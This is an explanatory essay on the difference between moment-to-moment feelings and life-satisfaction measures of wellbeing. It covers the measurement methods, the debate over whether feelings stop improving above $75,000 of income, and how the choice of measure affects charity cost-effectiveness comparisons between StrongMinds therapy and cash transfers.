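# Experienced and evaluative wellbeing: feelings in the moment against life satisfaction

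## The two kinds of wellbeing and how each is measured

In psychology and economics, subjective wellbeing means both how people say they feel and how they rate their own lives. The two can differ. A barman may like the people he works with, laugh most evenings and sleep well, but have once meant to be an architect and think he has wasted his chances. A trainee surgeon who spends most days tired and anxious may say without hesitation that her life is going the way she wanted. The barman would report higher wellbeing if they were asked about yesterday, but the surgeon would if they were asked about their lives. Anyone who wants to raise wellbeing has to decide which answer to use, and in practice that decision has often been based on cost.

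Experienced wellbeing, which researchers also call emotional wellbeing or affect, is how good or bad a person feels from moment to moment. Evaluative wellbeing is a person's judgement of their life as a whole. Kahneman and Deaton made the same distinction in an influential study of American survey data, *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (2010). The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) adds a third component, eudaimonia, which is the sense that one's life has meaning and that what one does is worthwhile.

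### Asking about feelings

The most direct way to find out how people feel is experience sampling, in which researchers prompt volunteers several times a day, once by pager and now by phone, to record where they are, what they are doing and how they feel. Michael Plant, a philosopher who founded the charity evaluator Happier Lives Institute, suggested the question "How happy do you feel right now?" in *Beyond saving lives* (2025), an episode of Spencer Greenberg's podcast Clearer Thinking. Because the question is about the present, the answer doesn't depend on memory. But the method is expensive and tiresome for the volunteers, and the prompts often miss short or rare events.

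The day reconstruction method is a cheaper substitute for experience sampling. Kahneman (2004), in *A Survey Method for Characterizing Daily Life Experience*, written with the economist Alan Krueger and three others, tried it on 909 employed women who had worked the day before. Each woman first divided that day into episodes, as if it were "a continuous series of scenes or episodes in a film". She gave each episode a short name, such as lunch with a friend, and noted when it began and ended. An episode usually ended when the place, activity or company changed. For each episode, she then reported what she was doing, where and with whom, and rated twelve feelings, including happy, worried and tired, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (very much). The women listed 14 episodes on average, each about an hour long.

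To score a day, researchers take the positive feelings in each episode, subtract the negative ones, and weight the result by time:

net affect of the day = sum of (hours in episode × net affect in episode) ÷ total hours

A day with two hours at +4 and six hours at +2 averages +2.5. Every hour counts the same, whether or not the person remembers it later.

Kahneman and his co-authors checked the diaries against an earlier experience sampling study. Tiredness and bad feelings rose and fell over the day in nearly the same way in both. The match on tiredness is more persuasive because tiredness followed a V shape, lowest in the middle of the day, whereas most people would guess that it climbs steadily. But the comparison used group averages, so it provides little evidence of how well any one woman recalled her own day.

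The simplest method is to ask yes/no questions about yesterday. Kahneman and Deaton used data from the polling company Gallup, which telephoned about 1,000 Americans a day. Interviewers asked, "Did you experience the following feelings during a lot of the day yesterday?" and then listed enjoyment, worry, sadness, stress and others. They also asked whether the person had smiled or laughed a lot. Kahneman and Deaton averaged happiness, enjoyment and smiling into a score for positive feeling, and worry and sadness into a score for "blue affect". About 85 per cent of people reported positive feeling, 24 per cent blue affect and 39 per cent stress. Because so many people say yes to the pleasant items, this format cannot distinguish a decent day from a wonderful one.

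### Asking about life as a whole

Surveys usually measure evaluative wellbeing with a single question. The most common is the life satisfaction question, typically worded "How satisfied are you with your life as a whole these days?" People now mostly answer on a scale from 0 to 10, although some surveys offer only four options, from very satisfied to not at all satisfied.

The main alternative to the satisfaction question is the Cantril ladder, which Gallup uses. The interviewer asks people to picture a ladder with steps numbered from 0 to 10, where the top is "the best possible life for you" and the bottom the worst, and to say which step they stand on now. Each person sets both ends of the scale for themselves. Americans in the Gallup data averaged 6.76. Kahneman and Deaton speculated that the ladder captures evaluation more purely than the satisfaction question does, because "satisfied"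 partly describes a feeling. The difference cannot be very large, because when Kapteyn, Lee and colleagues (2013) asked more than 4,000 Americans many such questions online for *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being*, the ladder and the various satisfaction questions grouped together statistically, separately from most of the questions about feelings.

The instruments take very different amounts of time to complete. In *The measurement of wellbeing*, Plant (2019) estimates around 30 seconds for a life satisfaction question and around 40 minutes for a reconstructed day. The women in the original diary study took between 45 and 75 minutes. Kapteyn and colleagues timed their respondents and found that one satisfaction question took about 12 seconds, Gallup's questions about yesterday took just under two minutes, and a shortened reconstruction covering a fixed list of activities took about six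 minutes. Even six minutes is a lot in a national survey that also has to cover work, health and housing.

Evaluative data are far more plentiful than data on feelings because a single life satisfaction question fits in almost any survey, and surveys have included one for decades. Researchers can therefore estimate how much unemployment, bereavement or disability changes a 0 to 10 satisfaction score. They have nothing comparable for feelings. Plant thinks of wellbeing as happiness, meaning a balance of enjoyment over suffering, and would rather measure that, but he recommended life satisfaction as a proxy because nothing better was available.

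### Why the answers diverge

Part of the reason is memory. In a 1993 experiment, Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson and colleagues had people hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people did this with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant but less so. The long trial is worse when scored moment by moment, because it contains all the pain of the short one and some extra. Yet when asked which trial they would repeat, about two thirds chose the long one.

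Kahneman's explanation is that people remember an episode by its most intense moment and its last one (the peak-end rule), and give almost no weight to how long it lasted (duration neglect). Rating a whole life is very different from remembering a minute and a half of cold water, but it also draws on remembered episodes. If memory drops duration, long stretches of mild contentment or mild misery will count for less in the rating than they did when the person lived through them.

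General beliefs can also displace memory of particular days. In older surveys that asked people which activities they enjoyed, time with their own children ranked highest. In the reconstructed days, looking after children scored 3.86 out of 6 for positive feeling, not far above housework at 3.73 and paid work at 3.62. Kahneman and his co-authors contrasted "I enjoy my kids" with "but they were a pain last night", though both can be true of the same parent.

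The life satisfaction question is also hard to answer. People don't regularly assess their whole lives and can't do it in twelve seconds, so they tend to answer an easier question, such as how they compare with other people or with what is normal for someone like them. Kahneman and his co-authors argue that the question reminds rich people that they are rich and divorced people that they are divorced, when they may not have thought about it all day. Their data fit this argument. Married women reported slightly higher life satisfaction than divorced women, but slightly less positive feeling.

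The Gallup data show a similar pattern in a much larger sample. A college degree went with a higher ladder score but made almost no difference to enjoyment, worry or sadness. Above about $75,000 a year, extra income also went with a higher ladder score but no better feelings. A headache or a day spent alone was relatively worse for feelings than for the ladder score, but these two results deserve somewhat less weight because interviewers asked about headaches, time alone and feelings for the same day, the day before the interview.

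The two measures diverge when people judge their life satisfaction by comparing themselves with others. Plant suggests in Clearer Thinking that people asked "how satisfied are you with your life?" often answer another easy question instead and report how happy they feel, which brings the two measures closer together.

### How closely the two agree

"Nobody claims that the two dimensions are independent," Kahneman told Gallup. How far they overlap is less clear, because published figures differ widely. In the 2010 analysis, every correlation between yesterday's feelings and the ladder was below 0.31, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. In the 2004 diary study, life satisfaction correlated 0.38 with the day's net affect. Greenberg, talking to Plant in 2025, cited 0.67 from a database of survey correlations. His figure relates agreement with "I am satisfied with my life"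 to the question "Right now, at this very moment, how happy rather than unhappy do you feel?" Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is under 10 per cent at 0.31 and about 45 per cent at 0.67.

Question format and day-to-day variation in feelings could account for much of this gap. Kapteyn and colleagues asked people the same questions twice, at least two weeks apart. Answers to a yes/no question about happiness yesterday correlated only 0.36 between the two occasions, compared with 0.49 for a version with five possible answers and 0.71 for the ladder. Some of the instability in the yes/no answers comes from the crude format, and some is real, since people have good and bad days.

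An unsteady measure cannot correlate strongly with anything. The standard formula is

observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

where reliability is the correlation of a measure with itself on a second occasion. For the yes/no happiness question and the ladder, the square root of 0.36 × 0.71 is about 0.51. So even if people's typical feelings matched their ladder scores perfectly, a survey that asked this one question about one day would show a correlation of only 0.51. Run backwards, an observed 0.31 would imply an underlying correlation of about 0.6. That is probably too generous a correction, because Kahneman and Deaton averaged several yes/no items and an average is steadier than any one of its parts. It does show how a low figure can arise between two things that are fairly closely linked.

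The diary study helps to separate the two causes. It had people rate a dozen feelings on a seven-point scale across the whole day, and still reached only 0.38. Coarse answers about feelings cannot explain that low figure, so the use of a single day seems to be the larger cause, although the study's satisfaction question allowed only four replies. Format also matters. *Economic development and emotional well-being*, a study of 33 European countries, used graded questions about several emotions and found a robust link between national income and feelings. It suggests that weak earlier results partly reflect poorer measures.

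Greenberg's correlation of 0.67 may be too high. If people answered both questions in one sitting, a passing mood could have affected both answers and raised the correlation. Asking about a single moment should have the opposite effect, because a moment is an even smaller sample of a life than a day. A question can also influence answers to the next one. When Kapteyn and colleagues asked how happy people felt yesterday directly after asking about life satisfaction, the answers behaved more like an evaluation of life than a report of feelings. The real correlation between how people usually feel and how they rate their lives probably lies between 0.31 and 0.67. A more precise estimate would require weeks of responses to phone prompts from a large sample, with the life satisfaction question asked on a separate day, and such data are scarce.

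### What governments measure

Official statisticians have largely settled on life satisfaction, and the OECD (2025) reports that 89 per cent of its member countries collect data on it. Its updated guidelines, *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), recommend three core questions, which together take about 60 seconds. The first is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", the second is about how worthwhile people find the things they do, and the third is "Over the past 7 days, how would you rate your pain on average?" All three use a scale from 0 to 10, and a survey with room for only one should keep the life satisfaction question.

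The 2013 edition included three questions about yesterday's feelings in the core set. The OECD still considers them valid but has moved them to an optional module, mainly because of the noise described above. A person's yesterday may have been unusual, and only a large sample evens that out. The OECD advises against using the module with fewer than 2,000 respondents and prefers at least 5,000. A question about pain replaced them in the core set, as one example of a feeling that works as a stand-alone question. The OECD states explicitly that pain does not represent feelings in general.

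Britain has kept feelings in its main set of wellbeing questions. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), written to help civil servants weigh wellbeing when they assess policies, sets out the four questions that the Office for National Statistics has asked since 2011. People rate, from 0 to 10, how satisfied they are with life nowadays, how worthwhile they find what they do, and how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday.

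To add up benefits, however, the Treasury uses life satisfaction. Its unit is the WELLBY, or wellbeing-year, which is a one-point gain on a 0 to 10 wellbeing scale, usually life satisfaction, for one person for one year. A programme that lifts four people by half a point for two years produces four WELLBYs. The Treasury values one WELLBY at £13,000, and *Measuring life satisfaction*, from the British housing charity HACT, gives the range as £10,000 to £16,000. The lower figure is based on what the government already pays for a year of healthy life, and the upper one on research on income and life satisfaction. The Happier Lives Institute compares charities in the same unit. Under this measure, a change that made the barman's evenings even more enjoyable would count as a benefit only if he also rated his life higher.

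## Income and the two measures in surveys and phone sampling

Researchers have compared the two kinds of wellbeing most thoroughly on income. Nearly all agree that richer people rate their lives higher on average. They disagree about whether richer people also feel better, and whether feelings keep improving with income once people are comfortably off.

Most researchers plot wellbeing against the logarithm of income. A linear-log relationship is a straight line on this plot, because each doubling of income goes with the same rise in the score, whether from $20,000 to $40,000 or from $100,000 to $200,000. Plotted against plain dollars, the same relationship is a curve that flattens as income rises. A real plateau, where money stops mattering, is flat on both plots, but Kahneman and Deaton complain that people have often mistaken the bend in the dollar curve for one.

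### The $75,000 plateau

Kahneman and Deaton thought they had found a real plateau, but only for feelings. They analysed more than 450,000 American responses from 2008 and 2009, grouped into brackets by household income. The table shows how average scores changed between the top three brackets. The t value is the difference divided by its standard error, and a difference with a t value below about 2 could easily be due to chance.

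| Measure | From $60,000–90,000 to $90,000–120,000 | From $90,000–120,000 to over $120,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder (0 to 10) | +0.23 (t = 19.7) | +0.23 (t = 19.4) |
| Positive feeling (0 to 1) | +0.008 (t = 4.4) | +0.004 (t = 1.9) |
| Blue affect (0 to 1) | −0.013 (t = 5.7) | +0.001 (t = 0.6) |
| Stress (0 to 1) | +0.002 (t = 0.4) | +0.006 (t = 1.5) |

The ladder score rose by the same amount at each step up in income. Feelings improved slightly at the first step and barely changed at the second. The top two brackets included more than 110,000 people, a sample large enough to detect very small differences.

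The $75,000 figure is the midpoint of a range inferred from income brackets. If feelings are the same in the top two brackets, they must have levelled off by $90,000, where the second-highest starts. They were still improving between the third-highest bracket and the second-highest, so they cannot have levelled off before $60,000. The data only place the threshold between $60,000 and $90,000, but people have quoted $75,000 ever since as if it were a measurement.

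Below the threshold, poverty was associated with worse feelings and with a larger emotional effect from other troubles. In households with incomes under $1,000 a month, average blue affect was 38 per cent for people without a headache and 70 per cent for people with one. In households with $3,000 or more, the figures were 19 and 38 per cent.

Kahneman and Deaton warned that they had compared people at different incomes and had not followed anyone through a change in income. Someone whose pay goes from $100,000 to $150,000 may well be delighted for a while.

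### Results from phone sampling

In *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, Killingsworth (2021) used experience sampling to look for the plateau. His phone app prompted volunteers at random moments, typically three times a day, to answer "How do you feel right now?" on a sliding scale from very bad to very good. He collected 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults, about half of whom also rated their life satisfaction on a similar slider.

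He found no plateau on either measure. Average feelings rose by 0.109 standard deviations per unit of log income up to $80,000 a year, and by 0.110 above it, so doubling income went with a rise of about 0.08 standard deviations in both ranges. Income correlated weakly with both measures, though more with life satisfaction (0.17) than with feelings (0.09).

Killingsworth suspected that the crude yes/no format had hidden the continuing rise in experienced wellbeing with income. Well over 80 per cent of richer people's answers about positive feelings were at the maximum, compared with only 5.5 per cent of responses on his slider.

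The weakness of Killingsworth's study is its sample of people who chose to use a happiness app. Their median age was 33, and only 36 per cent were men. Killingsworth replies that their incomes closely matched the census, and that their life satisfaction rose with income as it does in representative surveys. That is reassuring about life satisfaction, but less so about feelings, because there is no representative phone sample to compare them with.

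Diaries of the previous day also provide evidence against Killingsworth. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness*, a 2022 paper on income and daily life, lists several analyses of American and German time-use data that found no relationship between income and daily happiness. Killingsworth describes two of the same studies as finding less sadness among richer people. His own data partly fit this, since higher income went mainly with fewer bad feelings below $80,000 and mainly with more good ones above it.

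The link between income and feelings also depended on how important people considered money. It was more than four times as steep among people one standard deviation above the average in this respect as among those one standard deviation below it. People's sense of control over their lives statistically accounted for about three quarters of the link between income and feelings, although happier people may simply feel more in control.

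In Killingsworth's data, the two measures were not interchangeable, even with dozens of reports per person. A person's average feelings across prompts correlated 0.61 with life satisfaction on the matching slider, but only 0.43 with a five-item satisfaction scale and 0.38 with a four-option question. People had answered the latter two earlier, when they signed up.

### The joint paper and its critics

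Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked on the conflict together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Deaton took no part, and according to a note on the paper, readers should not assume that he endorses it. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers accepted that average feelings keep improving as income rises, and that Gallup's yes/no questions had a ceiling. They compared the questions to a dementia test that nearly every healthy person passes, which can distinguish degrees of dementia but not degrees of intelligence. Gallup's questions could likewise identify unhappy people but could not separate the contented from the delighted. The plateau found in 2010 might therefore show only that unhappiness stops falling above a certain income.

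To check, they went back to the phone data. They ranked people within each income bracket from least to most happy, then compared people at the same percentile across brackets. They split incomes at $100,000, roughly the top of the old $60,000–90,000 bracket after inflation. At the 15th percentile, feelings rose by 1.90 points out of 100 per unit of log income below the split and by 0.34 above it, which is not statistically different from zero. Per doubling of income, that is about 1.3 points below the split and 0.2 above it. By the 30th percentile the flattening had disappeared, with slopes of 1.33 below and 1.21 above. Among the happiest people, at the 85th percentile, the slope was steeper above $100,000. The evidence for this steepening (p = 0.023) is much weaker than for the flattening (p = 0.0002).

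In this account, the flattening among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent and the acceleration at the top roughly cancel out, so the average follows a straight line. The three suggest that heartbreak, bereavement and clinical depression may be the miseries that a high income doesn't relieve. They also stress that the differences in happiness are small. Median happiness was only about five points out of 100 higher at a household income of $250,000 than at $15,000. That is about four doublings of income, each of which went with a little over one point of happiness.

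Later reanalyses have weakened this compromise. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, objected that the three researchers had taken the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study and never estimated it. They had also fitted two separate lines that did not have to meet, and for the unhappiest 15 per cent the fitted score jumps upward at exactly $100,000, which nobody had predicted or explained. When Arslan estimated the shape of the curve from the data, a bend was not clearly better than a straight line. When he required the two lines to meet, the change in slope was not significant at any of the percentiles. Any flattening in his curves comes after $200,000, where there are few people.

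Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, assumed a single break in the relationship between income and feelings and estimated that it falls at around $200,000. Above that point, feelings stayed flat as income rose for people at every level of happiness, including the happiest. But only three income brackets, containing about 9 per cent of the sample, lie above the break, so the evidence for the flat stretch is thin. Bennedsen asks for more research before anyone draws a firm conclusion. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires* describes a further study by Killingsworth, which compared a large American sample with two groups of ultra-wealthy people and found happiness still rising. *Against a happiness ceiling*, a 2024 replication using British health survey data, also found no general ceiling, though gains were smaller for an unhappy minority.

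Killingsworth told Penn Today, his university's news site, that "if you're rich and miserable, more money won't help". Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*, object that the analysis cannot support this claim, because the unhappiest 15 per cent at $50,000 and the unhappiest 15 per cent at $200,000 are different people. Treating them as one group that gains or fails to gain from money requires assuming that the income differences cause the differences in happiness, and that people keep the same happiness rank when their incomes change. The second assumption is implausible because money solves some people's problems and not others'. A miserable person whose main trouble was debt might move well up the ranking after a raise.

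The $75,000 plateau in average feelings probably resulted from the questions used, and a plateau limited to unhappy people is unproven. Feelings seem to improve with income up to about $200,000, but only slightly. Above that, there are too few data to conclude much.

### What this does to advice about careers and giving

80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers that do good, had already used the plateau in its article *Everything you need to know about whether money makes you happy* (2016). The article reports that each doubling of income goes with about half a point more life satisfaction on a scale of 1 to 10. For feelings, it uses Kahneman and Deaton's graph, where the lines begin to flatten at a household income of about $50,000 and are flat by $75,000. Assuming that a typical household needs 1.9 times as much as someone living alone, it converts the upper figure to about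 $40,000 for a single person.

It advised readers to stop chasing a higher salary after that point and to look for fulfilling work, good relationships and health instead. Readers could add $20,000 to that salary level for each dependant and 50 per cent if they lived in an expensive city. It also said that giving some money away would probably reduce their happiness only slightly, and that the money would do far more for people in the poorest countries.

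Given the later papers, there is no good evidence that feelings stop improving at or near an income of $40,000 for a single person. The rest of the advice holds up better because it mostly depends on income having a small effect. Someone who gives away a tenth of their income, which is about 0.15 of a halving, would lose about 0.08 points out of 10 in life satisfaction, at half a point per doubling. At Killingsworth's rate, they would lose about 0.2 points out of 100 in how they feel. These estimates may be too high because, as 80,000 Hours points out, factors such as health can make people both happier and better paid. Killingsworth's results also support the article's exception for people who care a lot about money.

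The comparison between rich and poor recipients is sturdier still. 80,000 Hours estimated that a gift does about 25 times more for someone on $1,000 a year than for someone on $25,000. This follows from the linear-log form alone. Write the relationship as

score = a + b × log(income)

The gain from one extra dollar is the slope of this curve, which is b ÷ income. The slope is b/1,000 at $1,000 and b/25,000 at $25,000, so an extra dollar raises the score 25 times as much at the lower income. Because b cancels out, this ratio is the same whether income has a strong or weak effect on the score, as long as it has some effect.

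The figure of 25 applies only to small gifts. An extra $1,000 doubles the poorer person's income and raises the richer person's by 4 per cent, so the ratio of the two gains is log(2) ÷ log(1.04), or about 18. That ratio doesn't depend on b either.

Life satisfaction and feelings therefore both support giving money to poorer people, provided that both follow the linear-log pattern. If feelings level off at some high income, the case for giving to poorer people becomes stronger. The evidence on feelings is weaker at very low incomes. Killingsworth left out households on less than $10,000 a year, so his results don't directly show how income affects the feelings of people on $1,000. The international surveys that 80,000 Hours cites do include people that poor, and in them average happiness rises slowly with income, from 3.0 out of 4 at $2,000 to 3.3 at $32,000.

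Capra and Kniesner (2025), in *Daniel Kahneman's Underappreciated Last Published Paper*, take the joint paper to mean that extra income is worth no less to the rich than to the poor, and so argue against giving extra weight to poor people when governments compare costs and benefits. This seems to confuse percentages with dollars. If wellbeing rises in a straight line with log income, a 10 per cent raise adds the same amount of wellbeing at every income, but it takes far more dollars to give that raise to someone rich. For a dollar to do as much good at $200,000 as at $50,000, the line would have to be four times as steep at $200,000. The line does get steeper at high incomes among the happiest people, but Killingsworth and colleagues call this a small modulation "of a small effect".

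### Money against health and work

When we compare money with something else, b no longer cancels. A doubling of income raises the score by b × log 2 points, so a treatment that raises it by g points is worth g ÷ (b × log 2) doublings. For the same g, the smaller the effect of income on a measure, the more doublings the treatment is worth.

Kahneman and Deaton estimated the effect of each circumstance with the others held constant, and divided it by the effect of high income, meaning a household income of at least $4,000 a month. This amounts to roughly a fourfold difference in income. A headache had 4.45 times as large an effect as high income on positive feeling, but only 0.78 times as large an effect on the ladder. In raw scores, high income added 0.03 to positive feeling and 0.64 to the ladder, while a headache took away about 0.13 and 0.50. Someone choosing between curing headaches and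 quadrupling incomes would therefore choose the cure if they went by positive feeling and the money if they went by the ladder. The effect of a college degree, relative to that of high income, was larger on the ladder (0.48) than on positive feeling (0.03).

The headache figure may be inflated, because Gallup asked about headaches and feelings for the same day. A fairer test is whether a doctor or nurse has ever diagnosed the person with a chronic condition such as asthma, diabetes or cancer. Such a diagnosis had a weight of 1.36 on positive feeling and 0.48 on the ladder, a nearly threefold difference. That is about half the difference for headaches, but health still outweighs income on positive feeling and not on the ladder.

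Work produces an even bigger gap between the two measures. For *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day*, Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2009) interviewed 366 full-time employees and 348 long-term unemployed people in Berlin and Magdeburg, using the day reconstruction method. The employed rated their life satisfaction at 7.1 out of 10 and the unemployed at 4.6, but net affect averaged over all waking hours was 4.23 for the employed and 4.24 for the unemployed.

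Two differences between the unemployed and the employed cancelled out. The unemployed enjoyed nearly everything less. Their net affect was 5.0 at meals, compared with 6.2 for people with jobs, and 4.4 while watching television, compared with 5.3. But the employed spent almost six hours of an average day at work, where their net affect was only 2.7, lower than in any other activity. The unemployed had that time free and spent nearly twice as long with friends and other company. Knabe and colleagues calculated that if employed people kept their timetable but enjoyed their activities only as much as the unemployed did, their net affect would fall by 0.45 points. Switching to the timetable of the unemployed would raise it by 0.46. On Sundays, when few people work, the employed felt better than the unemployed.

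Only 15 per cent of the unemployed people whom the interviewers approached agreed to take part in the study, and the most dejected may have been the least willing. All the participants had been out of work for a long time, so we can learn little from the study about the first weeks after losing a job. But *Time use, unemployment, and well-being*, which used nationally representative British diaries from 2014 and 2015, found the same pattern of lower life satisfaction, less enjoyment of most activities, and more time spent on enjoyable ones.

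If life satisfaction rises by half a point with each doubling of income, the 2.5-point gap between employed and unemployed people in the German study is equivalent to about five doublings, or a thirtyfold rise. The unemployed households were also poorer, with €888 a month against €2,974, but by the same rule this difference explains only about 0.9 points of the gap. A charity that finds people jobs would therefore look far better than one that hands out the equivalent wages if both were judged by life satisfaction. These diaries give no reason to expect that the jobs would improve people's feelings over the day.

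## Charity comparisons when the measure changes

Lotteries provide better evidence of what money itself does than comparisons between rich and poor people, because chance decides which players win. For a study published in 2020, the economists Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed 3,334 people who had taken part in one of two Swedish lotteries between 1994 and 2011. Just over 400 of them had won at least 1.5 million kronor. The Swedish Institute for Social Research reported in *A large lottery win makes us more content with life* that these big winners were more satisfied with their lives than people who had won little or nothing, even after more than ten years. They also called themselves slightly happier, but that difference was not statistically significant.

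The winners were much more content with their finances, but no more content with their health, friends or family. Many had cut their working hours. One might have expected this to improve their feelings, given how little people in the German diary study enjoyed work.

The lottery results fit the survey pattern, in which money does more for evaluative wellbeing than for experienced wellbeing, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. The happiness question was "All in all, how happy would you say you are?", so respondents gave an overall judgement rather than a report of how they felt at a given moment or on a given day. With only 400 big winners, the survey could also have missed a small gain in happiness like the one Killingsworth's phone data would predict.

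If money raises life satisfaction more than happiness, a charity that hands out cash will look better when judged by life satisfaction than by happiness. How much better depends on how the charity it is compared with affects each measure.

### From trial results to WELLBYs

In 2019, Plant recommended life satisfaction as a stand-in for happiness and added that finding out when the two would lead to different priorities was "urgent and valuable". The Happier Lives Institute (HLI) has since put most of its effort into comparing therapy with cash. The main therapy charity is StrongMinds, which treats depression in Uganda and Zambia through weekly group sessions led by trained community members. The cash charity is GiveDirectly, which sends about $1,000 to very poor households.

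Few trials of therapy measure life satisfaction or happiness. Of the 250 results HLI gathered from trials in low- and middle-income countries, 225 came from what it calls affective mental health measures, which are self-reported symptom scales for depression, anxiety and distress. On one common scale, people report how often in the past two weeks they have felt "down, depressed, or hopeless", and whether they have been eating too little or too much. The mood questions are closer to experienced wellbeing than to a judgement of life as a whole, and the appetite question measures neither. HLI's WELLBY figures for therapy are therefore based mostly on depression questionnaires, although most people define the WELLBY in terms of life satisfaction.

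To put different scales on a common footing, HLI measures each effect in standard deviations, which express how widely scores are spread:

effect = (average score with treatment − average score without) ÷ standard deviation of scores

HLI then adds up the effect over the time it lasts to get a total in SD-years. It multiplies this by 2 to convert it to WELLBYs, because answers to the Cantril ladder around the world have a standard deviation of about 2 points. Suppose a course of therapy improves depression scores by 0.5 standard deviations at first, and the benefit fades in a straight line to nothing over two years. The total is half of 0.5 × 2, or 0.5 SD-years, which HLI would count as one WELLBY. HLI also adds an estimated benefit to the rest of the household and deducts for weaknesses in the trials.

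Multiplying by 2 assumes that an improvement of one standard deviation in depression is worth the same as one standard deviation of life satisfaction. If therapy relieved symptoms without making people much more satisfied or happy, the method would overstate its benefits.

### Testing the conversion

Dupret, McGuire and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Converting measures of mental health and wellbeing into WELLBYs*, using trials that had included both kinds of measure. HLI published the full version in November 2025. Across ten therapy programmes in poorer countries, the average effect was 0.37 standard deviations on symptom scales and 0.07 more on questions about subjective wellbeing, a ratio of 1.18. For cash transfers, the effect was 0.08 on symptom scales, and the ratio was 1.39. One cash study accounted for most of the difference, for reasons Dupret and colleagues could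 not identify, and without it the ratio was 1.08. Only the therapy result was statistically significant.

The charity comparisons were based on programmes' effects on each measure, not on how the measures correlate across people. In one of the therapy trials, treatment improved ladder scores by 0.23 standard deviations and distress scores by 0.14, although the two scores were barely correlated across people (about −0.14). A programme can thus move two measures by broadly similar amounts even when a person's score on one barely predicts their score on the other. The modest correlation between feelings and life satisfaction is therefore not, by itself, a reason to expect charities to rank differently on the two measures.

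Measuring subjective wellbeing instead of symptoms would multiply therapy's lead over cash by the ratio for therapy divided by the ratio for cash. With all the studies included, that is 1.18 ÷ 1.39, or 0.85, so the lead would shrink by 15 per cent. Without the outlying study, it is 1.18 ÷ 1.08, or 1.09, so the lead would grow by 9 per cent.

Both figures were calculated as if the existing estimates rested entirely on symptom scales. That is nearly true of the therapy estimate, but HLI's cash estimate combines 50 results from subjective wellbeing questions with 60 from symptom scales. If every result counts equally, allowing for this mix shrinks the 15 per cent cut to about 2 per cent and raises the 9 per cent gain to about 11 per cent. Using depression scales therefore doesn't seem to have exaggerated therapy's advantage by much, if at all.

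The main analysis pools happiness and life satisfaction, so it cannot show whether the two measures would rank the programmes differently. Dupret and colleagues also ran the comparison on smaller sets of trials with each kind of question alone.

| Effect relative to symptom scales | Therapy | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| All subjective wellbeing questions | 1.18 | 1.39 |
| Life satisfaction and ladder questions only | 1.20 | 1.31 |
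| Happiness questions only | 1.14 | 0.75 |

Therapy improved scores about equally on both kinds of question. Cash improved life satisfaction more than happiness, as the lottery win did. By the same arithmetic, judging by life satisfaction would reduce therapy's lead by 8 per cent, while judging by happiness would increase it by about half.

That is the most direct evidence available on how the choice of measure affects this comparison, but it is thin. Each of the separate figures comes from four to nine studies, and none of the differences is statistically significant. The happiness measures were all one-off ratings, some from a single question and others from longer questionnaires. None of the trials used experience sampling or the day reconstruction method, so we can learn very little from them about how therapy or cash changes people's feelings over an ordinary day.

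### StrongMinds against cash

Published estimates of StrongMinds' advantage have changed by much more than any of these adjustments would produce. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that mostly recommends health programmes in poor countries, reassessed HLI's figures in March 2023 and reached a much lower estimate.

| Estimate | WELLBYs per $1,000 to StrongMinds | Multiple of cash |
|---|---|---|
| Happier Lives Institute, 2022 | 77 | 9.2 |
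| Happier Lives Institute, March 2023 | 62 | 7.5 |
| GiveWell, March 2023 | 17 | 2.3 |
| Happier Lives Institute, November 2024 | 40 | 5.3 |

The 2024 figures come from *The wellbeing cost-effectiveness of StrongMinds and Friendship Bench* (2024), and HLI was still using them for StrongMinds in July 2025. *Giving to others* (Plant, McGuire and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the World Happiness Report, gives the same result as a cost of $24.77 per WELLBY for StrongMinds and $132.40 for GiveDirectly.

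Little of the disagreement in 2023 was about which measure to use. GiveWell cut the effect of therapy by 10 per cent because relief from depression might not translate fully into life satisfaction, and by another 20 per cent because depressed people's satisfaction scores probably vary less than other people's. It deducted more for other reasons: 20 per cent because people who have had therapy may tell interviewers what they want to hear, 15 per cent because journals favour positive results, and 25 per cent because programmes tend to work less well outside trials. It also assumed that other household members each gain 15 per cent as much as the person treated, where HLI had assumed 53 per cent.

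GiveWell based the 10 per cent cut partly on an earlier HLI review of five therapy programmes, in which the effect on subjective wellbeing was 0.89 times the effect on depression. The newer ratio of 1.18, from ten programmes, means the effect on subjective wellbeing was larger than the effect on depression. Dropping the cut would raise GiveWell's multiple from 2.3 to about 2.6, a small change given GiveWell's range of 0.4 to 7.5.

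GiveWell got a similar result when it replaced subjective wellbeing with disability-adjusted life years, a standard measure of health lost to illness and early death. On that measure, StrongMinds was about 20 per cent as cost-effective as GiveWell's marginal grants to its top charities, compared with about 25 per cent on life satisfaction.

Since then, the two organisations' estimates of the benefit have converged. The Happier Lives Institute (HLI) cut its estimate for each person treated, including the benefit to their household, from 13.2 WELLBYs in 2022 to 1.80 in 2024, which matches GiveWell's 2023 guess of 1.8. HLI now puts the household share at 16 per cent. Its multiple is still more than twice GiveWell's because StrongMinds has become cheaper. GiveWell used a cost of $105 per person, and HLI now uses $45.

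The largest remaining doubt is whether the programme works as well as the wider research on therapy suggests. A 2024 trial in Uganda by Sarah Baird and colleagues, which used a version of StrongMinds' model, found only a small effect. HLI gives this trial a weight of 20 per cent in its estimate because the participants were adolescents, the group leaders were young and inexperienced, and 44 per cent of participants never attended a session. These are fair reasons to discount the trial, but poor attendance can also happen outside trials, especially now that StrongMinds works mainly through partner organisations. Giving the trial much more weight would reduce therapy's lead by more than any plausible change of measure would.

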